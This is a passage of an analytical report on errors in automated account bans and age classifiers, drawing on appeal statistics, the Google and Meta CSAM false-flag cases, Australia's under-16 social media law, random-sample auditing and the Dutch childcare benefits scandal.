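| Rightly banned people who appeal | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| Right bans reversed by mistake | 30 | 20 |
| Total appeals | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Total reversals | 370 | 370 |

At Company A, most wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers recognise that most of those who appeal were wrongly banned. At Company B, nine in ten wrongly banned users give up without appealing, and reviewers reject most of the appeals from the rest. People outside the companies see only the bottom two rows of the table.

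The mix of bans also affects how many are appealed and reversed. A spammer who loses a thousand automatically created accounts won't appeal every ban, so a wave of such accounts lowers the share of bans that people contest. A ban for living in an unsupported country may involve no judgment about conduct, and Anthropic might reverse it because the user has proved where she lives. The company gives no breakdown of bans by cause, so the eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, stricter detection or many fake accounts.

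Slow replies may also lower the 10.6% reversal rate. Anthropic has warned users that replies are taking longer than normal. If thousands of people who appealed in June were still waiting when the period closed, their appeals count toward the total but cannot yet count as reversals.

If every reversal corrected a real mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in those six months. Estimating how many more there were would require reviewing a sample of the bans.

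### Reversal rates in Europe

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These include decisions to delete a post or show it to fewer people, so the 30% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 10.6%, which covers only banned accounts.

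Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives 59% for the year to March 2026. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that another body, User Rights, found 84.4% of the decisions it dealt with unjustified. Some of these authors work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that it is useful.

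Much of the difference comes from what each body counts. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default. It did this 7,378 times in the year, and saw the content in another 2,907 cases. The 59% covers only those 2,907 cases, and including the defaults would raise it to 88%. Where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, its figure was 72.1%.

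Even these lower figures don't estimate how often platforms are wrong. People who have already lost one appeal are more likely to appeal again if they have a good case. Many complaints also come from users who wanted a platform to act against a post it had left up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of those decisions.

There is hardly any independent evidence on closed accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. Platforms supplied the evidence it needed to decide fewer than 150 of them, and it overturned 35% of those. If platforms more readily supply evidence in cases they expect to win, the overturn rate across all eligible cases would be higher than 35%.

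Appeals Centre Europe does not accept cases about child sexual abuse material. People flagged for it have to appeal elsewhere, usually to the company that flagged them.

### When refused appeals count as accuracy

Companies that scan private messages for child abuse have to report their mistakes to the EU. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) includes these figures for European users:

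| | Appeals | Restored | Share restored | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% | 1.14% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| Meta, 2023 | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% | 0.32% |
| Meta, 2024 | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% | 0.12% |

Google's appeals concern accounts, while Meta's concern individual items such as images. Their error rates differ even more. Meta calculates its rate by dividing the number of items it restored by the number it acted against. This counts refused appeals and mistakes that nobody appealed as correct decisions, so Meta's error rate would be zero if it refused every appeal.

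Google instead counts the images that its hash-matching program flagged and a human reviewer did not confirm. This is a better measure of the program, but it is accurate only if the reviewer is always right. In 2024 Google counted ten such errors and reinstated 19 accounts. The two numbers measure different things, and a company may reinstate a user out of leniency, but they suggest that some accounts were worth restoring even though a reviewer had confirmed the flag.

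Human review can also reveal far more mistakes than appeals do. EFF, a digital rights group, cites a review of 75 accounts that LinkedIn had reported to European authorities in late 2021 because files matched known abuse images. Reviewers confirmed abuse material in only 31 of the 75.

### Two fathers and their photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track what turned out to be an infection. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation, and his wife forwarded several from his phone. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark.

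Mark's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier designed to detect abuse images not yet in any database flagged them. Human moderators then judged that the photos broke the rules. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures, and he lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photos. He also had his phone service from Google, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes for his other accounts.

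Mark appealed and explained the infection. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation. The law required the company to report what its reviewers believed to be abuse, and the San Francisco police were investigating within a week of the photographs. They obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and stored files.

The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. In December, Mark learned of the investigation from a letter. He sent the police report to Google with another appeal, which also failed.

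A day after Mark's troubles began, the same thing happened to a father in Houston, whom the newspaper calls Cassio. His paediatrician had asked for the photos, and Google closed his account while he was buying a house. A detective quickly cleared him after reading his messages to the doctor, but Google kept the account closed.

Google defended both decisions. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. A further search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and couldn't check it because he had lost access to his Google files, but he thought it was probably a family morning he had wanted to record.

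The reporter, Kashmir Hill, saw Mark's photos and found the flag understandable, which makes the case a serious problem for human review. The moderators saw the same images as the classifier, and an image doesn't show who asked for it. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its staff would recognise medical conditions, but this only helps if the condition is visible.

Suppose a reviewer who sees only the picture puts the probability of abuse at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A second reviewer who sees only the same picture has no reason to disagree. Now suppose the father produces a doctor's message asking for the photograph, and such a message is 200 times as likely to exist if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds of abuse fall to 19 to 200, a probability of about 9%. The police asked for evidence of this kind. Google had Mark's explanation, and later the police report, but still relied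 on the images.

Neither father recovered his Google account. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that one of them got back some of the data Google had given the police. Both flags would count as correct under the counting method Google uses in Europe, because a person had confirmed them.

Google says its matching of known images has an extremely low false positive rate, but Mark's and Cassio's photographs were new. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* reports that the company suspended about 270,000 accounts over such material in the first half of 2022. If one in a thousand of those suspensions was a mistake, about 270 people would have been wrongly suspended in six months.

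Google has since changed its appeals process. It now reviews up to two appeals in each such case, and the user can add information for the second. It may also issue a warning or restrict particular services instead of closing the whole account. Under these rules, Mark might at least have kept his phone number.

In other cases the classifier correctly flagged the file, but the company wrongly blamed the account holder. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes a *New York Times* report about a mother in Colorado who waited four months to get her account back after her nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo uploaded a widely used research dataset without knowing that it contained abuse images. He reported it to a child safety organisation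 but remained locked out of his account for months. A reviewer who checks only whether the file is illegal will uphold both flags.

### Meta's bans since 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Instagram and Facebook accounts. More than 500 contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*, and many said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem.

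A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He appealed for a month, and in June a human moderator apparently checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, the company banned him again, this time on Facebook too. Meta restored his Facebook account after two days, but not his Instagram account.

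A 21-year-old woman in Texas faced the same accusation for just over two weeks. Meta didn't tell her which post had led to it, and she could only guess that it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. She had already appealed when the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. Meta restored her account about seven hours later.

Google also restored the account of a user named Watkins a day after a reporter enquired about it, according to the NZ Herald. She had tried for more than a month to get the decision reversed. Such reversals strongly suggest that the evidence to clear these people was available all along and that nobody had looked at it properly.

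News reports are weak evidence of how common the mistakes are, because reporters choose cases that look convincing. In July 2025 Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, 6,350 innocent users would have lost their accounts. That would give reporters more than enough cases to write about, and so would an error rate of 10%.

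The complaints did not stop in 2025. CTV News found a Canadian who had lost the account for her spray tanning business. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* reports that more users, including a great-grandmother in Massachusetts, came forward after the station covered Meta's efforts to improve account recovery.

### What an appeal needs

A useful notice identifies the act or file that led to the decision. Mark received a list of possible reasons, and the woman in Texas had to guess. Companies have a good reason to keep a classifier's signals secret, since detailed explanations teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, but naming the post reveals very little. For an abuse image, the company can give the date and a description without sending the image back.

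The same information lets outsiders review the case. When Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post that led to a suspension, platforms sometimes say they cannot find it, or send the user's profile text instead. If a company cannot find the evidence for a ban, its own reviewers will also have trouble checking the ban.

A new reviewer helps mainly when they also receive new evidence. In Ryan's case, a human reviewer repeated the mistake. European disputes have had more encouraging results. User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then corrected its own decision. The rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another, so the explanation evidently helps only if someone at the platform is willing to read it.

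Delay can do as much harm as the original mistake. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. A Dutch woman who sold dresses through Instagram lost customers from April until August, when the BBC's questions got her account reinstated. A company can reduce the harm while it carries out a careful review. Anthropic lets banned users export their data without having to ask, though it may limit the export depending on the violation. In abuse cases, a company has good reason to lock the suspicious files at once, but it doesn't need to cut off the user's phone service.

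A user can win an appeal, even by default, and still be unable to log in, because the European bodies cannot force a platform to comply. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

Restoring the account may not be enough either. Ryan's apology did not prevent a second ban, and the classifier may flag him a third time if it still receives the signals that caused the mistake. A company could record which file a reviewer cleared and why, so that the file does not trigger the same accusation again, but it could not safely exempt someone from every future abuse check.

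## How missed people are found

A user whom Meta or Google wrongly bans has good reason to complain, but the 15-year-old boy from the earlier example, whose account scored 0.4, has none to tell OpenAI that it mistook him for an adult. Other people rarely know about such mistakes, so many are discovered by accident or after some harm. For example, OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after her name was public.

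### Why an operator's own records hide misses

Organisations often learn the true answer for a case, called its label, only if their own earlier decisions picked that case out. In 2017 the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant will skip his trial only if a judge releases him. Similarly, when a classifier flags users for an age check, reviewers establish the ages of only those users, and the ages of the rest remain unverified.

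An operator that relies on these records will see no misses. It knows only about the minors the classifier flagged, so recall appears to be 100%.

A classifier retrained on the same records will keep missing the same kinds of people. Suppose a service has 1,000 users who are minors. Of these, 800 often mention school, and the other 200 mostly talk about cars. The classifier flags 720 of the first group and 10 of the second, and reviewers confirm all 730. If developers train the next version only on reviewed flags, almost 99% of its examples of minors will mention school. It may get better at telling pupils from teachers, which would reduce wrong flags, but it will have only ten examples of minors from the second group. If the developers also add the unflagged accounts as examples of adults, the result is worse, because 190 minors who talk about cars will be labeled "adult" and the classifier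 will learn to treat talk about cars as a sign of adulthood. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because they would confirm the same 730 flags.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses differences between decision-makers. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's records show how people behaved after release, including some whom stricter judges would have jailed. An operator can do something similar if it has used several thresholds. Reviews of accounts flagged at a threshold of 0.4 show which people a threshold of 0.6 would miss, but not which people were missed below 0.4.

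### Checking a random sample

To learn about the accounts that no threshold has caught, somebody has to check some of them. Suppose a service has 10 million unflagged accounts and reviewers establish the true age of 3,000, chosen at random. They find no minors. If a share m of the unflagged accounts belonged to minors, the chance of this result would be (1 − m) to the power of 3,000. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nobody:

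(1 − m)^3,000 = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.001

If reviewers check a random sample of 3,000 accounts that the classifier labeled as adult and find no minors, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed minors is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, the rule of three. Among 10 million such accounts, there could still be about 10,000 missed minors. If the reviewers had found six minors in the sample, the best estimate would be 20,000, with a 95% range from about 7,000 to 44,000.

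Both calculations assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only 67% of minors and find none in 3,000, there could still be up to about 15,000 misses instead of 10,000. If they mistake 1% of adults for minors, they will report about 30 misses even when there are none. The check on the sample therefore has to be more accurate than the classifier. For age, that probably means checking a document. Some people will refuse to show one, and minors have more reason to refuse than adults. If 300 of the 3,000 refuse, the upper bound no longer holds, because all 300 could be minors.

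The rarer the category, the more accounts reviewers must read to find missed people. In the earlier example of 100 million users, the age classifier missed 1.2 million minors among 86.7 million unflagged accounts. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 42 of them, enough to estimate the total at roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million. The violence classifier missed 100 people among almost 100 million. To have a 95% chance of finding one, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about three million users. At ten minutes per user, this would take 20 reviewers more than twelve years. Reading three million innocent people's messages would also be a far greater intrusion than most of the wrong flags.

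For such rare categories, an operator can instead plant test cases. If experts write 200 realistic conversations by people planning violence and the classifier flags 150, its recall on these is 75%, plus or minus about six percentage points. This method costs little and invades nobody's privacy. But the experts can only write the kinds of conversation they think of, and the classifier's designers have probably thought of the same ones.

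### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed people are often most common just below the threshold, so reviewers find more of them per hour there. Suppose 500,000 of the 10 million unflagged accounts have scores just below it, and 4% of these belong to minors, as do 0.1% of the other 9.5 million. The service has missed 20,000 minors in the first group and 9,500 in the second. The table shows three ways to allocate 3,000 checks.

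| Checks near the threshold | Checks elsewhere | Missed minors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 150 (simple random sample) | about 2,850 | 9 | 9,900 |
| 750 | 2,250 | 32 | 7,300 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 62 | 8,200 |

When reviewers sample one group more heavily than another, they need to weight each checked account by the number of accounts it represents. With 1,500 checks in each group, an account near the threshold represents 333 accounts and one from elsewhere represents 6,333. Multiplying the 60 minors found near the threshold by 333 and the average of 1.5 found elsewhere by 6,333, then adding the results, gives the true total of 29,500. Without the weights, the average of 61.5 minors in 3,000 accounts would give an estimate of about 205,000, seven times too many.

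The even split finds the most individuals, but the middle row gives a more accurate estimate of the total. When reviewers check few low scores, finding one more minor among them changes the estimate by thousands. An operator who wants to correct individual cases should therefore sample more heavily near the threshold than one who mainly wants to know the miss rate.

Reviewers should still check some low scores. A classifier meant to detect minors may give a score of 0.02 to those who talk about cars, and a sample taken only near the threshold would miss them. U.S. Bank's "below threshold" tests had this weakness. The random part of the sample is also the best material for retraining, because it contains minors the classifier did not recognise.

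### Unflagged food benefit cases

Each month, US states audit a random sample of households that receive food benefits, whether or not anyone suspects an error. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood based a simulation of AI-assisted checks on these audits, so the data include errors that the simulated AI tool misses.

From October 2027, states whose errors amount to 6% or more of the benefits they pay out will have to fund part of those benefits themselves. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above that limit. The table shows how many got below it when reviewers checked only the AI tool's flags, and how many did when reviewers went on to search unflagged cases in the ordinary way.

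| Assumption about the AI tool | Flags only | Flags, then unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of the errors visible in a file | 19 | 26 |
| Flags 60% of them | 17 | 25 |
| Flags all of them | 21 | 27 |
| Can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |

Ordinary review of unflagged cases made the result much less dependent on the tool. When the tool could detect fewer kinds of error, five states dropped out with flags alone, but only one did with flags and ordinary review combined. Ordinary review contributed most to the result, since reviewers who had a risk score but no AI flags got 25 jurisdictions below the limit, while the flags mainly reduced the resources needed.

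The reviewers in the simulation checked unflagged cases in order of risk rather than at random. This is a sensible way to correct errors, but a state could not use it to estimate how many remain, so the monthly audit is still necessary.

A flag can also lead reviewers to miss a second error in the same case. In the combined method, reviewers did not search flagged cases further, so any other errors remained. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged to them, instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions below the limit fell from 26 to 24. The number fell less when the tool flagged fewer errors, because an unflagged case could still get an ordinary review. Searching the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, but usually at a higher cost.

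### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, gives the best-known result, that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. They had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures count accounts rather than children, and one child may have had several accounts, including some she no longer used. The figures also leave out the accounts that platforms failed to remove.

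To learn about children the platforms had missed, the regulator, eSafety, surveyed 898 parents in January and February 2026. Platforms have to guess the ages of account holders, but a survey can ask about the accounts of children whose ages are known. Among parents whose child had an account on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the law took effect, about 69% said the child still had it. The figure was 64% for Facebook and 49% for YouTube. Two thirds of the parents whose child had kept any account said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked for an age check.

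A second survey, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (July 2026), questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Parents in the first survey had reported a much larger fall, from 49.7% to 31.3%. Their children included some 8- and 9-year-olds, which may explain part of the difference, but parents also don't always know what their children do online. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23% to 33%.

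Only about a third of the children who had an account before the law took effect said they had lost one because of it. The 357 who still had an account gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for an age check | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
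| They used a trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the limit | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They hid their location with a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account, but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

Half of these children had an account that no check had ever tested. A more accurate face scan would have helped with fewer than one in five. The last row covers perhaps only nine children, but it shows that appeal review can create misses as well as fix wrong flags.

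Later figures are no better for the platforms. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 60 had been asked to complete an age check and 105 had kept or created an account. Stanciuc's *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports* (2026) cites August data in which teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point. But some press figures exaggerate the failure. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) mentions research in which 85% of a group aged 12 to 17 still used restricted platforms, but the law doesn't apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, and some platforms work without an account.

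Stanciuc reports that Meta said in August that it had blocked over 750,000 under-16 accounts on Facebook and Instagram. By 30 November the figure was 1.5 million, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026). If both figures count the same thing, Meta found about as many accounts in those few months as it had before. Some will be new accounts that children opened after losing their first, but the rest had gone unnoticed for months.

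Wrongful blocking seems to have been much less common. eSafety had received some complaints from people aged 16 or over, but concluded that the problem was not widespread on any platform. This evidence is stronger than a lack of complaints about missed children would be, because people who wrongly lose an account have a reason to complain. The judgement is still rough, because the surveys covered families with children under 16 and could not count blocked people aged 16 or over. The two findings are consistent, since platforms that rarely ask for proof of age will block few people aged 16 or over and miss many children.

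### How children passed the checks

At least one platform wrote to users who had given an age under 16 and offered them an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. The aim was to avoid blocking older users, but the regulator thought it obvious that many children under 16 would take the check hoping to pass. The earlier base-rate arithmetic supports this concern. Suppose 1,000 users say they are 15, and 20 of them are actually 16 or older. If a face scan wrongly passes 25% of the 15-year-olds and correctly passes 90% of the others, 263 users will pass, and 245 of them will be 15. The regulator notes that face scans make more errors for children close to 16, which makes them a poor choice for this group.

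Some platforms also let users repeat the scan. Good practice is no more than five attempts, but eSafety found platforms that allowed ten or more. If 15-year-olds had a 20% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 67% would pass within five attempts and 89% within ten. Repeated scans of one face are not fully independent, so these figures are probably too high for a child who sits still in the same light, but less so for one who changes the lighting or puts on make-up.

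Repeating the same check does further harm when a platform later suspects it made a mistake. On some platforms, a user who has passed a face scan and is then flagged again can choose another face scan. In its guidance, the regulator asks for a second, stronger method in these cases, such as a bank record or an identity document. The same principle applies to new evidence in an appeal.

Document checks can fail too. A 15-year-old named Clemmie told reporters that Instagram had closed her account, then restored it and treated her as 53 after she scanned her mother's ID. A reviewer who saw the user's age jump by 38 years would probably have asked for a selfie to compare with the photo on the ID.

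### Reports by parents and strangers

A parent who reports a child's account supplies a reliable date of birth, which the classifier lacks. Several platforms made reporting difficult. eSafety found that some were hard to contact without an account and that others had forms mentioning only children under 13. Some demanded proof that the person reporting was the parent, such as a lawyer's letter, but did not ask the same of a parent who vouched that a child was 16.

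When a report got through, a moderator often looked for signs on the account that the user was a child, found none and left the account open. The moderator was examining much the same material that had not raised suspicion before. In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 reported accounts belong to children, and moderators find visible evidence on 40% of those 800. They close 320 accounts and leave 680 open. Of the open accounts, 480 (71%) belong to children. A lack of evidence on the account is therefore a poor reason to reject a report from someone with better information.

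Believing every report would also be dangerous, because a classmate with a grudge, a former partner or an organised group could get an adult's account closed just by claiming that she was 14. In its guidance, the regulator asks platforms to take reasonable steps against such vexatious reports. Some platforms have found a good compromise, which is to respond to a report with an age check instead of accepting it at face value or asking a moderator to guess. The victim of a malicious report then loses a few minutes and some privacy instead of her account.

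Even a check prompted by a report becomes harassment if it happens every week. A platform could ignore further reports about someone who has proved her age with a document that matches her face, unless there are signs that the account has changed hands. It should not give the same protection to someone who has passed only a face scan, because a 15-year-old who passed once by mistake would then be protected from every later report. The number of reports is also a poor guide, since one parent knows more about a user's age than 500 strangers who have seen the same post.

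The regulator often learns of missed children when they ask it for help with bullying or with intimate images that someone has shared. It does not report their accounts to the platforms. During consultations, people had warned that children would stop asking for help if they expected to lose their accounts. The regulator knowingly leaves some misses uncorrected, but it is worse for a bullied child to tell nobody than to keep an account she should not have.

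### Legal action against the platforms

A platform breaks the Australian law if its systems fall short of reasonable steps, not each time it misses a child. The regulator, eSafety, has to prove the shortfall, taking into account what was technically possible and what it would have cost. In March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of these cases by the middle of the year. In July, it said the investigations were continuing and that it still had concerns about all five.

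That month the Senate sent a bill, intended partly to improve access to evidence, to an eight-week inquiry. According to Maguire (2026), in *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*, the bill would let the regulator demand information from social media companies, app stores and age-checking firms, and would double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Stanciuc reports that by October the communications minister, Anika Wells, was saying that the regulator had more powers and was using them to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services. No case had yet begun. In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law itself, from Reddit and from a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project.

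The first penalty came on 9 December, a day before the law's first anniversary. The Queenslander reports that TikTok received a A$364,000 fine for allegedly withholding documents from one of the investigations. Surveys can show that many children still have accounts, but the regulator needs the companies' records to learn which checks failed and what the companies knew.

It could also ask each platform to check a random sample of Australian accounts that list an age of 16 or over. If 2% of those accounts belonged to children under 16, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 such accounts, enough to estimate the share to within half a percentage point. The main drawback is that adults in the sample would have to prove their age although nobody suspected them of anything.

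## Who is answerable for a wrong decision

Australia's age law holds the platform responsible for children it fails to find, and does not penalize a moderator who reviewed a 14-year-old's account and left it open. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system's error leads to a false accusation, because the company that built the classifier, the managers who chose the threshold and the employee who confirmed the flag can all blame one another.

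### Presence, power and answerability

A promise that a human reviews every decision can mean only that each case appears on someone's screen. It can also mean that the outcome changes if the reviewer disagrees. Or it can mean that someone is answerable for the decision, so that the affected person, a court or an employer can demand an explanation and act if the explanation is bad.

Discussing a decision, having the power to make it and being answerable for it can fall to different people. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the account of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter, but only the company's leaders had the power to refer it to the police. American law makes an airline captain answerable for her aircraft even while the autopilot is flying it. A government minister may resign over thousands of decisions she never saw.

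The duty to explain a wrong decision and the duty to pay compensation for it can also fall on different parties. Someone wrongly accused of fraud needs an explanation from a person who knows the file, and compensation from an organisation that can afford it. If reviewers had to pay for their mistakes out of their salaries, they would choose whatever was least likely to get them into trouble, and a reviewer of violent threats, for example, would probably refer everybody.

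An accountable reviewer has both power and answerability, along with the means to use her power well. She needs:

- authority to reverse the decision without asking someone who has not read the case
- the reasons for the flag, and ideally evidence that the classifier did not have
- enough time to examine both
- a record of her own reasons, which she writes before she learns how the case turned out
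- somebody outside her team who can demand those reasons and overrule her

Without the last two, she could be careless or prejudiced for years before anyone noticed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the Netherlands has paid childcare benefits to parents who work or study. The state covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families. It pays in advance, calculates the final entitlement later and reclaims any excess, so the poorest parents have the most to repay if they lose their entitlement.

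In 2013 the tax authorities, which run the scheme, began scoring applications with a risk model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on investigations by the Dutch data protection authority and parliament. Developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model then gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

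The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is unconvincing because an applicant's answer to the citizenship question contributed to the score.

The civil servants were present and had considerable power, because they could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. They met few of the other conditions:

| Condition | In the Dutch system |
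|---|---|
| Authority | Staff could accuse a parent of fraud, but strict rules left them little room to adjust the consequences |
| Information | Staff did not learn why an application had a high score |
| Recorded reasons | Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer |
| Someone to answer to | Administrative judges readily sided with the authorities |

It is unclear how much time staff had for each case, but even with more time they would not have learned what had raised the score. The review also came too late to count as confirmation review, because the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone.

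A reviewer who doesn't know why a system flagged a file has to search all of it for something wrong, and will often find it. If a form has 20 entries and an honest parent gets each one right 97% of the time, about 46% of honest parents will make at least one mistake. A reviewer who treats any mistake as confirmation will uphold nearly half of the wrong flags, and her findings will seem to show that the model works. Because the model was trained on applications that officials had classed as inaccurate, such findings could also raise the scores of similar families.

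Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of answers from an inquiry by the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists tiny errors that led the authorities to reclaim the whole benefit. They include a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing signature.

The authorities used another automatic rule to decide whether a parent had meant to cheat, the question that most needed human judgment. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. She then lost the right to repay in instalments, although the debt could reach tens of thousands of euros. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right.

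Better-informed reviewers would have helped only some of these families. Amnesty does not blame the model for all the harm, and the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the inquiry's main report, concludes that flawed laws had removed the distinction between fraud and mistakes. A reviewer who knew why the model had chosen a file could still have reclaimed a year's benefit because of a missing signature.

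Some officials also added their own prejudice. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if everyone in the alert had been guilty, that would have been no reason to suspect the other 97%. Officials chose to run this search, so giving staff more discretion would not necessarily have made the system fairer.

An earlier parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each, a total of at least €570 million. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

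It is much harder to find anyone who answered for a particular decision. The 2024 inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the authorities and the courts. It insisted that the events resulted from choices individuals made, but it did not investigate what the officials involved had intended. Victims asked why the state had picked them, and the inquiry could not give each of them an exact answer. Many of these parents could have found out if reviewers had recorded their reasons.

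The inquiry warned that such a scandal could happen again tomorrow. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### When the nearest person takes the blame

So many people contributed to the Dutch scandal that hardly anyone answered for it individually. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. The opposite can also happen, when the last person to handle the case gets nearly all the blame.

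A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the control room, and a related gauge misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

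Pilots are in a similar position. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. The manufacturer knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the crew the specified time to take over. Under this standard, only the pilot can be at fault if the handover goes wrong.

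Shops such as Sainsbury's can follow the same pattern when they attribute mistaken ejections to "human error". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) recounts the response to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, which also followed this pattern. All three companies that had helped to produce the face recognition system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" work and said that face recognition had not failed. The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

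Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it produces 100 leads, 4 of them correct, and the detectives compare faces about as well as the untrained volunteers did with the hardest wrong matches. They would accept about 20 of the 96 wrong leads and 3 of the 4 right ones, so about seven out of eight accepted leads would still point to an innocent person. Leaders who give detectives such a tool are responsible for many of the resulting mistakes, even if each detective could have been more careful.

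Accusations against operators are sometimes fair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was glancing down. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The company's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver's inattention and the company's design could both be inexcusable, since blaming one doesn't excuse the other.

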